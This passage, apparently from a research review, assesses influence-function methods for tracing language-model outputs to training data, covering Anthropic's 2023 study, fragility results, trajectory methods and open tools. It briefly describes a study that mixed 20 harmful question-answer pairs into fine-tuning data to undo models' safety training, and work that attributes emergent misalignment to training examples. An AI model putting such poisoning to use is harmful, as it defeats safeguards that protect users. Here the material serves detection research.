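Anthropic ran the check on the 810-million-parameter model but not on the models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. The study's main conclusions come from comparing small and large models, and the check covers only the least surprising results, because the 810-million-parameter model's top sequences mostly just share words with the query. Accurate scores at that size make accurate scores at 52 billion parameters more likely, but the largest model's scores also include the extra block approximation,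 which Anthropic tested only on the smallest model.

The random sample is a less obvious weakness, because the study's conclusions come from the few highest-scoring sequences among 10 million. A random sample of 500 has about a 1 in 20 chance of containing even one sequence from the top 0.01%. A good correlation over such a sample mostly shows that the method orders ordinary texts correctly, and is little evidence of how well it handles the highest-scoring ones.

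### The evidence for fragility

Koh and Liang found good agreement between influence scores and retraining for an image network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this agreement holds for other networks. They removed one training example, continued training from the already trained parameters, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. They mainly used the Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the values in each list are ordered and is 1 when the orders match.

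They started with a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Since they did not approximate the Hessian, approximation errors cannot explain these results.

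On handwritten digits, with weight decay and the test image that the model found hardest, the correlation was 0.87 for the 2,600-parameter network, 0.51 for a 44,000-parameter network, and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. The correlation also varied with the test image. For ResNet-50 on a dataset of everyday objects, it was 0.36 for the hardest image and 0.09 for one of median difficulty. Weight decay did not always raise the correlation. On the same dataset, a shallower ResNet had a correlation of 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it.

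In the 2,600-parameter network, the estimates were accurate for the 100 most influential training images and much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of the scores. This is mildly encouraging for Anthropic's study, because if the same were true of language models, the highest-ranked training examples would have the most reliable scores. But Anthropic's models have up to 52 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over.

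Basu and colleagues' largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and the correlations fell below 0.15. But when they trained the original model for two more passes over the complete dataset, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing a single image, so the low correlations may reflect problems with the retraining measurement as much as flaws in the scores. They suggest removing groups of examples instead. The measurement problem should be worse for a language model with hundreds of millions of training sequences.

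Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on modern language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one task they mixed 20 harmful question-and-answer pairs into a set of harmless ones, which was enough to undo the models' safety training. They then used each method to pick the training example that most influenced a harmful answer, and counted the pick as correct if it was one of the harmful examples. The table gives the percentage correct for Llama 2.

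| Harmful share of the data | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf (a faster approximation) | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

Representation similarity uses no gradients and instead finds the training examples whose internal activations are closest to the query's. At the 8% share, random guessing would be right 8% of the time, so the gradient product's score of 0.1% means that it almost always ranked a harmless example first. In one case, the gradient product and LiSSA both attributed instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. A few harmless examples with large gradients may have dominated the ranking for every query, which would fit Koh and Liang's warning about high-loss examples.

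Li and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. The three gradient-based methods scored 98% or 99% on Llama 2 at matching an arithmetic problem to training problems of the same type, but between 14% and 39% at matching sentences by grammatical transformation.

The benchmark also treats examples of the same kind as the query as the most influential ones, without measuring their influence. This assumption is plausible for the harmful data, but it favours methods based on similarity. The benchmark did not test EK-FAC, and all its models were fine-tuned, whereas Anthropic studied pretraining. The results are strong evidence against using LiSSA or DataInf to screen a fine-tuning set for rare harmful examples, but they bear only indirectly on Anthropic's scores.

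### Does a more local question rescue the method?

Bae and colleagues accept that influence scores predict retraining badly in neural networks, but argue that critics have compared the scores with the wrong quantity. They removed random training images one at a time, 20 for each network, and compared influence estimates with three definitions of the true effect of removal. The table shows the Spearman correlations for handwritten digits.

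| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, correlations between roughly −0.44 and 0.44 are hard to tell from zero. All values in the first column and most in the second fall in that range, while every value in the last column is above it. So the influence scores estimate something real, and calling the method "fragile", as Basu and colleagues do, is unfair when it is judged as an estimator of the PBRF.

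The reply gives much less support to claims about how a model learned. Saying "the model learned this from that passage" implies that a training run without the passage, or without passages like it, would have turned out differently. In the first column, the scores did not predict what a model trained without the image would do.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' proof, which links influence functions to the course of training, might help, but it applies only if training runs long enough. It isn't clear that language models meet this condition, because they usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, and developers stop training well before convergence. In Bae and colleagues' small language model, a two-layer transformer, unfinished training was the largest source of the gap between influence scores and the results of retraining.

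### Methods that follow the training run

If the finished model holds too little information about how it got there, the obvious remedy is to use the training run itself. Suppose the run uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each step. Leaving example $z$ out of step $t^\ast$ shifts the parameters slightly. Each later step changes that shift $\delta$ into $(I-\eta H_t)\,\delta$, where $H_t$ is the curvature at step $t$. After the last step, $T$, the query's loss $\ell$ has changed by approximately

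$$\eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_T)^\top\Bigl[\prod_{t=t^\ast+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_t)\Bigr]\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^\ast}).$$

Suppose an example shifts the weights in a direction with curvature 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each later training step multiplies that shift by 0.9, so about 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. In a direction with curvature 0.001, 99.5% is left. Later training can therefore erase an example's effect in high-curvature directions while leaving most of it in low-curvature ones, so it matters when the model saw the example.

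The influence formula reappears as a special case. If the example takes part in all of $K$ steps, and its gradient and the curvature $\sigma$ stay constant, its effects add up to

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta\sigma)^k=\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}.$$

As $K$ grows, this approaches $1/\sigma$, the inverse curvature. After 50 steps, it is 0.995 for a curvature of 1, where the inverse is 1, but only about 5 for a curvature of 0.001, where the inverse is 1,000. Stopping early has much the same effect as damping.

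SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds on this idea. It divides the run into a few segments, treats gradients and curvature as constant within each, and combines the segments. It needs several saved checkpoints but does not have to repeat every step. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, instead differentiates the query's loss backwards through every update the optimiser made, which gives the exact first-order effect of each example in that run. It needs the data order and a run that it can replay.

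Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors in a related method, an efficient version of the formula above. They removed one example from one training step, replayed the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the real effects with the method's estimates. The largest correctable error came from the optimiser. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, which carries momentum from earlier steps and rescales the step for each parameter. A version for AdamW raised the Spearman correlation between estimated and real effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried, and from 0.16 to 0.28 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

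At a learning rate twelve times lower, the corrected method reached 0.67 on the same Llama model. Accuracy was also higher for examples near the end of the run, because the straight-line approximation adds a small error at each remaining step. Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate this error for each example without retraining, and in their tests its ranking of the examples correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors. An investigator could use these estimates to discard the least trustworthy scores. Because the errors build up over many steps, a full pretraining run is close to the worst case for this kind of method.

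In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC's predictions against retraining. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, then used MAGIC to score each 512-token block of training text. They removed many random subsets of blocks, retrained each time, and ranked the subsets by the actual change in loss. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the correlation between this ranking and the one predicted by adding up the scores of the removed blocks.

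MAGIC failed numerically over a full run of 30,518 steps. The gradient it carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even the lower rate compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number, and 45% of the blocks had no finite score. Capping the gradient gave every block a score, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each of those tests used 12 subsets, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

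Influence scores predicted retraining much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model and scored only the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four stretches and at least 0.99 in three of them. A plain gradient product scored near zero on the same subsets. In the smaller model, extending a stretch to 400 steps lowered the LDS to −0.08, but the batch size changed at the same time, so the length may not be the only cause. Lee and colleagues did not test SOURCE, a natural comparison, because it exceeded their computing budget.

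Even accurate scores did not carry over to another training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser and scored the same blocks again, the correlation between the two rankings was between −0.01 and 0.09. The patterns for kinds of text did carry over. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data, and among the most harmful 5% about as often. If the same is true of large language models, the scores may identify the most influential page only for a single run, but could show which kinds of page in the data are influential across runs.

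Influence functions might behave differently here because EK-FAC scores are computed from the final parameters and do not depend on the order of the training data. That could make the scores more stable across training runs, but it is also one reason they can fail to reflect what happened during training.

### Disagreement between methods, and the success of keyword search

The choice of method matters about as much as the choice of run. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Scores agreed moderately within a family. Agreement between families was low and varied by task, but was similar across models.

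Schoenegger and Roth infer that the families capture only partly overlapping notions of influence, and that a full account may need several of them. That may be right, but two methods can also disagree because one is wrong. Comparing the methods can't show which one, so investigators need a case where they already know the answer.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents that state invented facts, such as that a particular function always returns the same value. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned them from those documents. The test queries used wording that did not appear in the documents. The researchers scored each method by recall. If $N$ documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that the method ranks in its top $N$.

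BM25, a keyword-ranking formula related to TF-IDF, did well throughout. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. TRAK, a method that compresses gradients with random projections, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and to zero when the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the queries. The other gradient-based methods, including SOURCE, stayed below 0.35. On a second task, about rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. Representation similarity, which clearly did best in Li and colleagues' tests, did poorly throughout. A method's rank evidently depends a lot on the benchmark.

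Keyword search beat the gradient-based methods partly because each invented function had a unique name, and the search formula rewards rare shared words. The gradient-based methods had access to the same names but mostly failed to use them. The researchers traced this failure to how these methods combine tokens. The relevant evidence sits in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it.

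The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the gradient of the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

where the expression on the right is the gradient of the negative log-odds. Suppose the model has learned a fact and predicts its key token with probability 0.99, while an unrelated name in the same document has probability 0.05. The factor $1-p$ is 0.01 for the key token and 0.95 for the name, so the irrelevant token gets 95 times the weight.

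The researchers tried two fixes: using the log-odds gradient, which drops the factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with the plain gradient product, recall rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the first fix, 0.30 with the second and 1.00 with both. The log-odds gradient also improved retraining results on an older fact-tracing benchmark by up to 4.9 times for TRAK, EK-FAC and the gradient product.

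Anthropic's scores use the ordinary loss and add up all the tokens, so they probably underrate texts that state something the model already knows well. Another copy of a text that the model predicts with 99% confidence would change the model very little, so a score near zero is a good estimate of the PBRF but a poor guide to where the knowledge came from. Anthropic's filter for spurious sequences may also discard genuine evidence, because it removes texts whose influence is concentrated in only one or two tokens, and in the invented-fact experiments that evidence was confined to a few.

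### What a high score licenses one to say

Among 100,000 sequences, EK-FAC's top result for the inflation query on the 810-million-parameter model was an article about Social Security that mentions the Consumer Price Index. The score supports the claim that if the finished model gave this article slightly more weight, and only its MLP weights could change by a small amount, it would become more likely to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The effect would also be larger than for the other sequences in the sample. The inflation query was one of the five in the PBRF check, so there is direct evidence for the method on this query. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the same claim relies on extrapolation.

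The score does not show that the model learned about the index from this article, because many other texts mention the index and a model trained without this one would almost certainly still have learned about it. It also does not show that the article would rank first after a second training run. A low score shows even less, because the model may have already learned the text.

Claims about kinds of text are better supported, because researchers can remove a whole kind and retrain. Lee and colleagues did this with their arithmetic data. When they deleted worked examples from the data for further training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of text at random. It solved 126 after they deleted single arithmetic facts, and deleting either of the other two kinds of arithmetic text made little difference. The effects of deleting the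 four kinds ranked in the order that the influence scores had suggested, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 24. Worked examples probably had such a large effect partly because they were in the same format as the test.

Anthropic's claim that larger models learn from more abstractly related text is about kinds of text, so a test like this one could check it. Anthropic did not run such a test, but outsiders can run one on small models with open training data, such as Pythia.

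## Which models, datasets and tools can outsiders use, and what do they lack?

Pythia is the closest public match to the models that Anthropic compared. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained it in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and published the weights, the training corpus and many checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). The corpus, the Pile, mixes web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. All eight sizes trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain any difference in the kinds of text that small and large Pythia models draw on.

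The largest Pythia model has less than a quarter as many parameters as Anthropic's largest, and the whole family trained on little text by later standards. *Dolma* (2024) compares several models with about a billion parameters and reports that Pythia trained on nearly ten times fewer tokens than OLMo-1B, which implies roughly 300 billion for Pythia. Pythia scored 50% on a set of easy science questions and OLMo-1B scored 58%, though Pythia did slightly better on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Pythia may lack some abilities only because it trained on too little text, which would limit the behaviours outsiders can trace with it.

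OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also publishes their training data. The first corpus, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens. *OLMo* (2024) lists the steps that produced it: filtering by language, quality and content, removing duplicates, mixing the sources and splitting the text into tokens. Removing duplicates helps attribution, because measuring the effect of deleting one copy of a passage underestimates the effect of deleting them all.

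*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation of OLMo models, which come in three sizes. Ai2 released the weights, data, code, training logs and thousands of checkpoints. Pretraining had a long stage on a general mix of text and a final "midtraining" stage on more specialised data. An investigator who searches only the general mix will miss whatever the model learned in the final stage. The release also includes the data used to turn the base models into assistants, which few developers publish.

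| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 models | 810 million, 6.4, 22 and 52 billion | Private |
| Pythia | Eight, from 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile, roughly 300 billion tokens seen in training |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | Dolma, 3 trillion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | Two named mixes, for pretraining and midtraining |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3 |

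Anthropic's two smallest models have near equivalents in Pythia, and its 22-billion-parameter model falls between two sizes of OLMo 2. Neither family reaches the 52 billion parameters of Anthropic's largest model. Comparing small Pythia models with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 would cover more of the range, but those models also differ in their training data and in how long they trained. Isolating the effect of size requires staying within one family, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, well below the size at which Anthropic found the most abstract influences.

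### What the tools compute

*Kronfluence*, whose main contributors are Juhan Bae, Omkar Dige and Adil Asif, is the open library closest to Anthropic's own method, and Bae was an author of the 2023 study. Given a trained model and its data, the library fits K-FAC or EK-FAC factors and then scores every pair of query and training text. It works on linear and convolutional layers. Because attention layers consist mostly of linear ones, outsiders can include the attention weights that Anthropic held fixed, but not the token embeddings. The contributors describe it as research code without a stable release.

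*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kronfluence can handle models up to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Kronfluence neither compresses training gradients nor stores them for reuse, so each new set of queries requires another pass over the training data.

EleutherAI's Bergson covers more methods. It computes EK-FAC influence and includes the first open implementations of MAGIC and SOURCE, which follow the training run, and of TrackStar, a variant of influence functions that compresses the gradients so that searches can cover more text. Quirke and colleagues compared the four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small, old language model, on Wikipedia text. They retrained it on 400 subsets of the data and measured how well each method predicted the results for 50 queries.

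| Method | Correlation with retraining (LDS) |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

They advise using the method closest to MAGIC that one's computing resources allow. Almost nobody has the resources to run MAGIC itself on pretraining, because it has to replay the whole run. Its backward pass needs the parameters from every step, and saving them all would take too much disk space. For a run of $N$ steps, MAGIC's original scheme saves about $\log N$ copies and recomputes the rest, which takes computation proportional to $N\log N$. Bergson adds a scheme that saves about $\sqrt N$ copies and keeps the computation proportional to $N$. For 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, that means 100 saved copies instead of about 13, and roughly a thirteenth of the computation.

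SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints, and Pythia and OLMo 2 come with the ones it needs for pretraining. The developers of Llama and Qwen publish only the final checkpoint. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders can therefore use SOURCE and MAGIC on those models only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

The Bergson paper also reports a retraining experiment on a model much larger than GPT-2. The experiment fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, whose developers had filtered biosecurity text out of its pretraining data, on 130 million tokens, most of them from a dataset of hazardous knowledge. MAGIC scored each token by how much it helped the model on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring tenth of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth. This is good evidence that attribution can work at this scale. But the run was short and trained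 only small added matrices, so it doesn't show that the same accuracy is possible for pretraining.

Anthropic's queries each had a fixed completion, but Bergson also lets users query a behaviour. The user samples several responses to a prompt, another language model grades how strongly each shows the behaviour, and the grades determine the query gradient. Jaburi and colleagues used this method in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Removing the training examples identified by the method reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

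The newest of these libraries is *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026). Much of its speed comes from choosing between two exact ways to represent a layer's gradient. For a layer with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, and a sequence of $T$ tokens, the library can store the full matrix of $N_iN_o$ numbers or only the activations and output gradients, which take $T(N_i+N_o)$ numbers. With 512 tokens, 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full matrix takes 67 million numbers and the second method takes 10 million.

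The faster form can depend on how many texts are compared. Comparing one query with one training text through this layer takes about 5 billion operations in the compact form and 69 billion with full matrices. Comparing 100 queries with 100 texts takes about 54 trillion operations in the compact form but only 7.5 trillion with full matrices, because the library builds each matrix once and uses it 100 times. dattri-LLM estimates how many operations each form needs for each layer and picks the one that needs fewer.

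Liu and colleagues report that it runs on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and that it scaled to a 110-billion-parameter model, twice the size of Anthropic's largest, on four H200 graphics processors (GPUs). The computation was much lighter than Anthropic's, though. Each run scored only 512 training sequences, and where a library allowed it, they compressed each layer's gradient to 64 by 64 numbers. For the layer in the example above, this leaves 4,096 numbers out of 67 million. They tested accuracy only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

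The largest of those models was Olmo 3. Its training was continued on 512 short sequences in 16 steps, and the run was then replayed with single sequences removed. The test confirms that outsiders can attach the library to Ai2's training code without changing that code, but it did not cover the trillions of tokens the model had already been trained on.

Ai2's OLMoTrace finds long stretches of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them. It searches the full corpus instead of a sample, and it takes seconds. But it doesn't estimate how any document affected the model. A sentence about George Washington being the first President might match thousands of pages, and the results don't show whether removing one or all of them would have changed the answer. The tool also misses texts that make the same point in other words. OLMoTrace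 is useful for establishing that a passage was in the training data, which is a necessary first step in tracing an answer to that passage. Outsiders can't take this step for a model whose data is private.

### The search budget

A scan the size of Anthropic's (10 million sequences, or 5.12 billion tokens) would cover 1.7% of the tokens used to train Pythia, but only 0.17% of a corpus the size of Dolma. If 1,000 documents in Dolma state a fact, a sample of this size will contain one or two of them on average, and none about 18% of the time. If only 100 documents state it, the sample will miss them all about 84% of the time. An outsider who scans the same number of tokens from a modern corpus is therefore probably searching much less thoroughly than Anthropic did.

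Published timings give a rough idea of how long scoring takes. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, ran EK-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with four A100 GPUs. Scoring 100 training texts for one query took 94 seconds. (Their discussion gives 500 texts at one point, but the experimental design and results table give 100.) At that rate, scoring ten million texts would take 109 days. The same calculation for the 13-billion-parameter version, on eight GPUs, gives 218 days.

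These figures are probably far too pessimistic. Computing gradients takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 5.12 billion tokens through a 7-billion-parameter model take about $2.2\times10^{20}$ operations. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need 20 days, and four of them would need five. Wu and colleagues wrote their code as a demonstration and timed it one query at a time, which may explain why it was over 20 times slower than this estimate.

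Smaller models reduce the computation further. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) timed several methods on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Comparing gradients directly, without a curvature matrix, took about 1,370 seconds for 10,000 examples, or 16 days for 10 million at the same rate. So a university group with a few GPUs can match Anthropic's search on a small model, and with efficient code on a medium-sized one. Searching all of Dolma with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 32 GPU-years, even at the efficient rate.

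Storing compressed gradients lets an investigator run new queries without processing the training data again. Anthropic found full gradients too slow to read back from disk, but compressed ones are far smaller. If TrackStar keeps 1,024 two-byte numbers for each of 64 weight matrices, one sequence takes 131 kilobytes and 10 million take 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. The drawback is lower accuracy, since TrackStar had the lowest score in Bergson's comparison with retraining.

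Kachler and colleagues go further and train a small text-embedding model to imitate the rankings that gradients produce. Scoring a text then takes one pass through the small model, which they found to be 35 times faster than running a gradient method on the model under study. They also report that accuracy drops significantly on kinds of text the small model did not see in training, a serious drawback for anyone hoping to find a surprising source. The rankings it imitates leave out the curvature matrix, so at best it reproduces a simpler score than Anthropic's.

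### When only the weights are public

Many of the strongest models that outsiders can download come without their training data. Researchers have worked around this in two ways.

One option is to fine-tune the model and attribute its outputs to the fine-tuning data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, Mistral and two sizes of LLaMA 2 on 5,183 scientific abstracts. They then gave each model the first three sentences of an abstract to continue, and used EK-FAC to rank 100 training abstracts, including the original. The original ranked in the top five 81% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and 64% of the time for Mistral. A random ranking would put it there 5% of the time (five places out of 100), not the 1% given in their table.

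The result shows that EK-FAC runs on models of this size and can find relevant text. The test is fairly easy, though, because the original abstract covers the same subject as the query and contains the query's opening sentences, so a keyword search would probably also do very well. The experiment also leaves out whatever the models learned in pretraining, which is most of their knowledge.

The other workaround is to choose a public corpus and assume that the model trained on it. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The paper mainly proposes learning how much weight each group of parameters should get in an influence score. Its tests on larger models used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and assumed that Llama's pretraining had included it. They used 99,642 sequences of 512 tokens,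 about 1% as many sequences as Anthropic searched.

A test on 500 queries trained the model for one more step on each query's top-ranked text and measured how much more likely the query became. With a method called LoGRA, the gain was 1.78%, or 1.92% with the learned weights. Training on a randomly chosen text lowered the likelihood slightly.

This test does not depend on the assumption about Llama's data, because a text can help the finished model in one extra training step whether or not the model has seen it before. Li, Le and colleagues have good evidence that their scores find helpful text, which is enough for comparing attribution methods. The evidence is much less useful for finding out where Llama 3 learned something. If OpenWebText was not in the pretraining data, the top-ranked page is not a source, and if it was, the real source may still be among the trillions of tokens that Meta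 has not published.

### From a fine-tuned assistant back to its pretraining data

With an open corpus, researchers can try to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pretraining text, a task Anthropic left for future work. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for dolly-v2-3b in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. The software company Databricks made dolly-v2-3b by fine-tuning a Pythia model to follow instructions, so its pretraining corpus is the Pile.

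Bao and colleagues handle fine-tuning by assuming that it stays close to where it started. They treat the fine-tuned parameters $\theta^{\text{ft}}$ as the minimum of the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$, where $\theta^{\text{pt}}$ are the pretrained parameters. If a pretraining text shifts $\theta^{\text{pt}}$ by a small amount $\delta$, the fine-tuned parameters shift by $\alpha(G_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\delta$, where $G_{\text{ft}}$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Putting the usual influence formula in place of $\delta$ gives

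$$-\,\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top\,(G_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,(G_{\text{pt}}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{\text{pt}}).$$

Bao and colleagues drop the leading $\alpha$, which scales every score equally. There are now two inverse matrices, one for each stage of training, and EK-FAC approximates both.

The new matrix determines how much of a text's effect survives fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $\sigma$, the surviving fraction is $\alpha/(\sigma+\alpha)$. Fine-tuning therefore removes most of the effect in directions that its data strongly constrains and preserves most of it elsewhere. With $\alpha=0.0001$, a curvature of 0.01 leaves about 1% of the effect, and a curvature of 0.000001 leaves about 99%.

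Databricks did not train dolly with this penalty, so the penalty is an assumption made after the fact. Bao and colleagues offer some support for it. In the two pairs of models they measured, fine-tuning moved the weights by no more than 8% of their overall size.

Researchers tested the method on BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned 560-million-parameter model, by checking whether it ranked sentences that state a fact above others. The two-stage formula did better than the ordinary one, keyword search and the other baselines, but only with very small damping. At 0.0001, most of the advantage disappeared. Even the best setting was far from perfect. The benchmark also assumes that the model learned a fact from the sentences that state it, and the researchers did not test this by retraining.

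For dolly, they compared embeddings of the question and of Wikipedia articles in the Pile, kept the closest articles, and scored those for influence. When asked where fortune cookies originated, dolly answered China. The highest-scoring article contradicts that answer. It says that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China, and that people in Kyoto were making a very similar cookie in the 19th century.

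That could be a real effect, since a text that repeatedly mentions fortune cookies and Chinese restaurants may well strengthen the link between the two. But the embedding filter guaranteed that the candidates would be about the right subject, and the search left out the rest of the Pile, which could easily contain a web page repeating the mistake. The example shows that the calculation can be run on a real assistant, but it doesn't show that the calculation found the source of the error.

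Bao and colleagues also checked Anthropic's decision to leave out attention weights. On a transformer with 1.6 million parameters, EK-FAC scores correlated at 0.61 with those from a slower, more exact calculation when they included attention, and at 0.52 when they used only the MLP weights. The attention weights were a quarter of the parameters and contributed 14.5% of the influence. Bao and colleagues conclude that leaving them out is a reasonable way to reduce computation for large models. That seems fair for a rough ranking, although the drop in correlation is not negligible, and a model this small may be a poor guide to one with 52 billion parameters.

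### What stays with the developers

The open releases are research models. Commercial developers keep their products' training data private, both for pretraining and for the later stages that teach the model to behave as an assistant. OLMo 2 shows that a developer can publish all of this data, and its assistant versions let outsiders study how fine-tuning examples shape answers. Walsh and colleagues compare those assistants with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are now old and were not the strongest models of their time. Outsiders can't use the OLMo 2 assistants to study behaviour that appears only in more capable systems.

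Better tools don't close this gap. dattri-LLM's 110-billion-parameter run used a Qwen model, whose training data is private.

Developers also have an advantage because they can save gradients as training computes them. dattri-LLM can capture each example's gradient during an ordinary run and store it in compressed form, so a developer who planned ahead could finish pretraining with a searchable record of the whole corpus. Each gradient would belong to the parameters at that step, so the record would suit methods that follow the training run better than it would suit EK-FAC. Someone who starts after the release has to compute every gradient again, and would also have to repeat the training to get gradients for the steps between published checkpoints.

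## Do larger models learn from more abstractly related text?

Grosse and colleagues describe the effect of model size as one of the most consistent patterns they observed. The most influential training texts for their 810-million-parameter model tended to share short strings of words with the query, while those for their 52-billion-parameter model tended to share the query's theme, often in quite different words. Most of the evidence consists of examples, so its strength depends on how the researchers chose and scored them.

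### The paired examples

For eight queries, the paper prints one influential text for each of these two models. The three role-play queries show the same change. The table gives the other five, with each text's influence score.

| Query | Text shown for 810 million | Score | Text shown for 52 billion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should an assistant trade helpfulness against harmlessness? | A comment about online parody | 0.681 | An article on designing safe objectives for AI agents | 0.126 |
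| A comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister | A post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination | 2.570 | Satire about Brexit dividing a Scottish island | 0.096 |
| A word problem about selling clips | A court document about clips in a lift accident | 0.411 | A worked example about average numbers of friends | 0.081 |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | A binary search written in Java | 0.015 |
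| "Inflation is often measured using" | An economics text that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | Jumbled quiz answers that name the Consumer Price Index | 0.055 |

In the first query, a user suggests that an assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness modules take turns giving way to each other. The assistant refuses because this "encourages a race to the bottom". The influential training text for the small model shares only the phrase "a race to the bottom" with that answer. The text for the large model discusses how to stop a cleaning robot from doing damage while it tries out new strategies, a similar problem in a different situation.

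The parody is the best-supported of the five examples because Grosse and colleagues describe whole lists of texts for it instead of single texts. The assistant's answer makes Nickelback the official government band and replaces hockey with a game called ball-in-a-cup. All of the small model's top 50 texts contain keywords like these. The large model's top 50 are satire on British and American politics, fake news articles, and parodies of public figures or cartoon characters.

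The same change is less sharp for the maths and code queries. Grosse and colleagues replaced the variable names in their code queries so that a name like "binary_search" could not reveal the algorithm. The small model's top 100 texts for the binary search query contain real code, but it is less closely related to the query than the code in the large model's top texts.

Queries about simple facts are the exception. For the inflation query, both models' texts contain the answer, and Grosse and colleagues say the top 100 texts for such queries often do too, at all four model sizes.

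The gradients suggest how the change could come about. At a single token, the gradient for a layer's weights is $g\,a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient at its output. Leaving out the curvature, the match between the gradients at two tokens is

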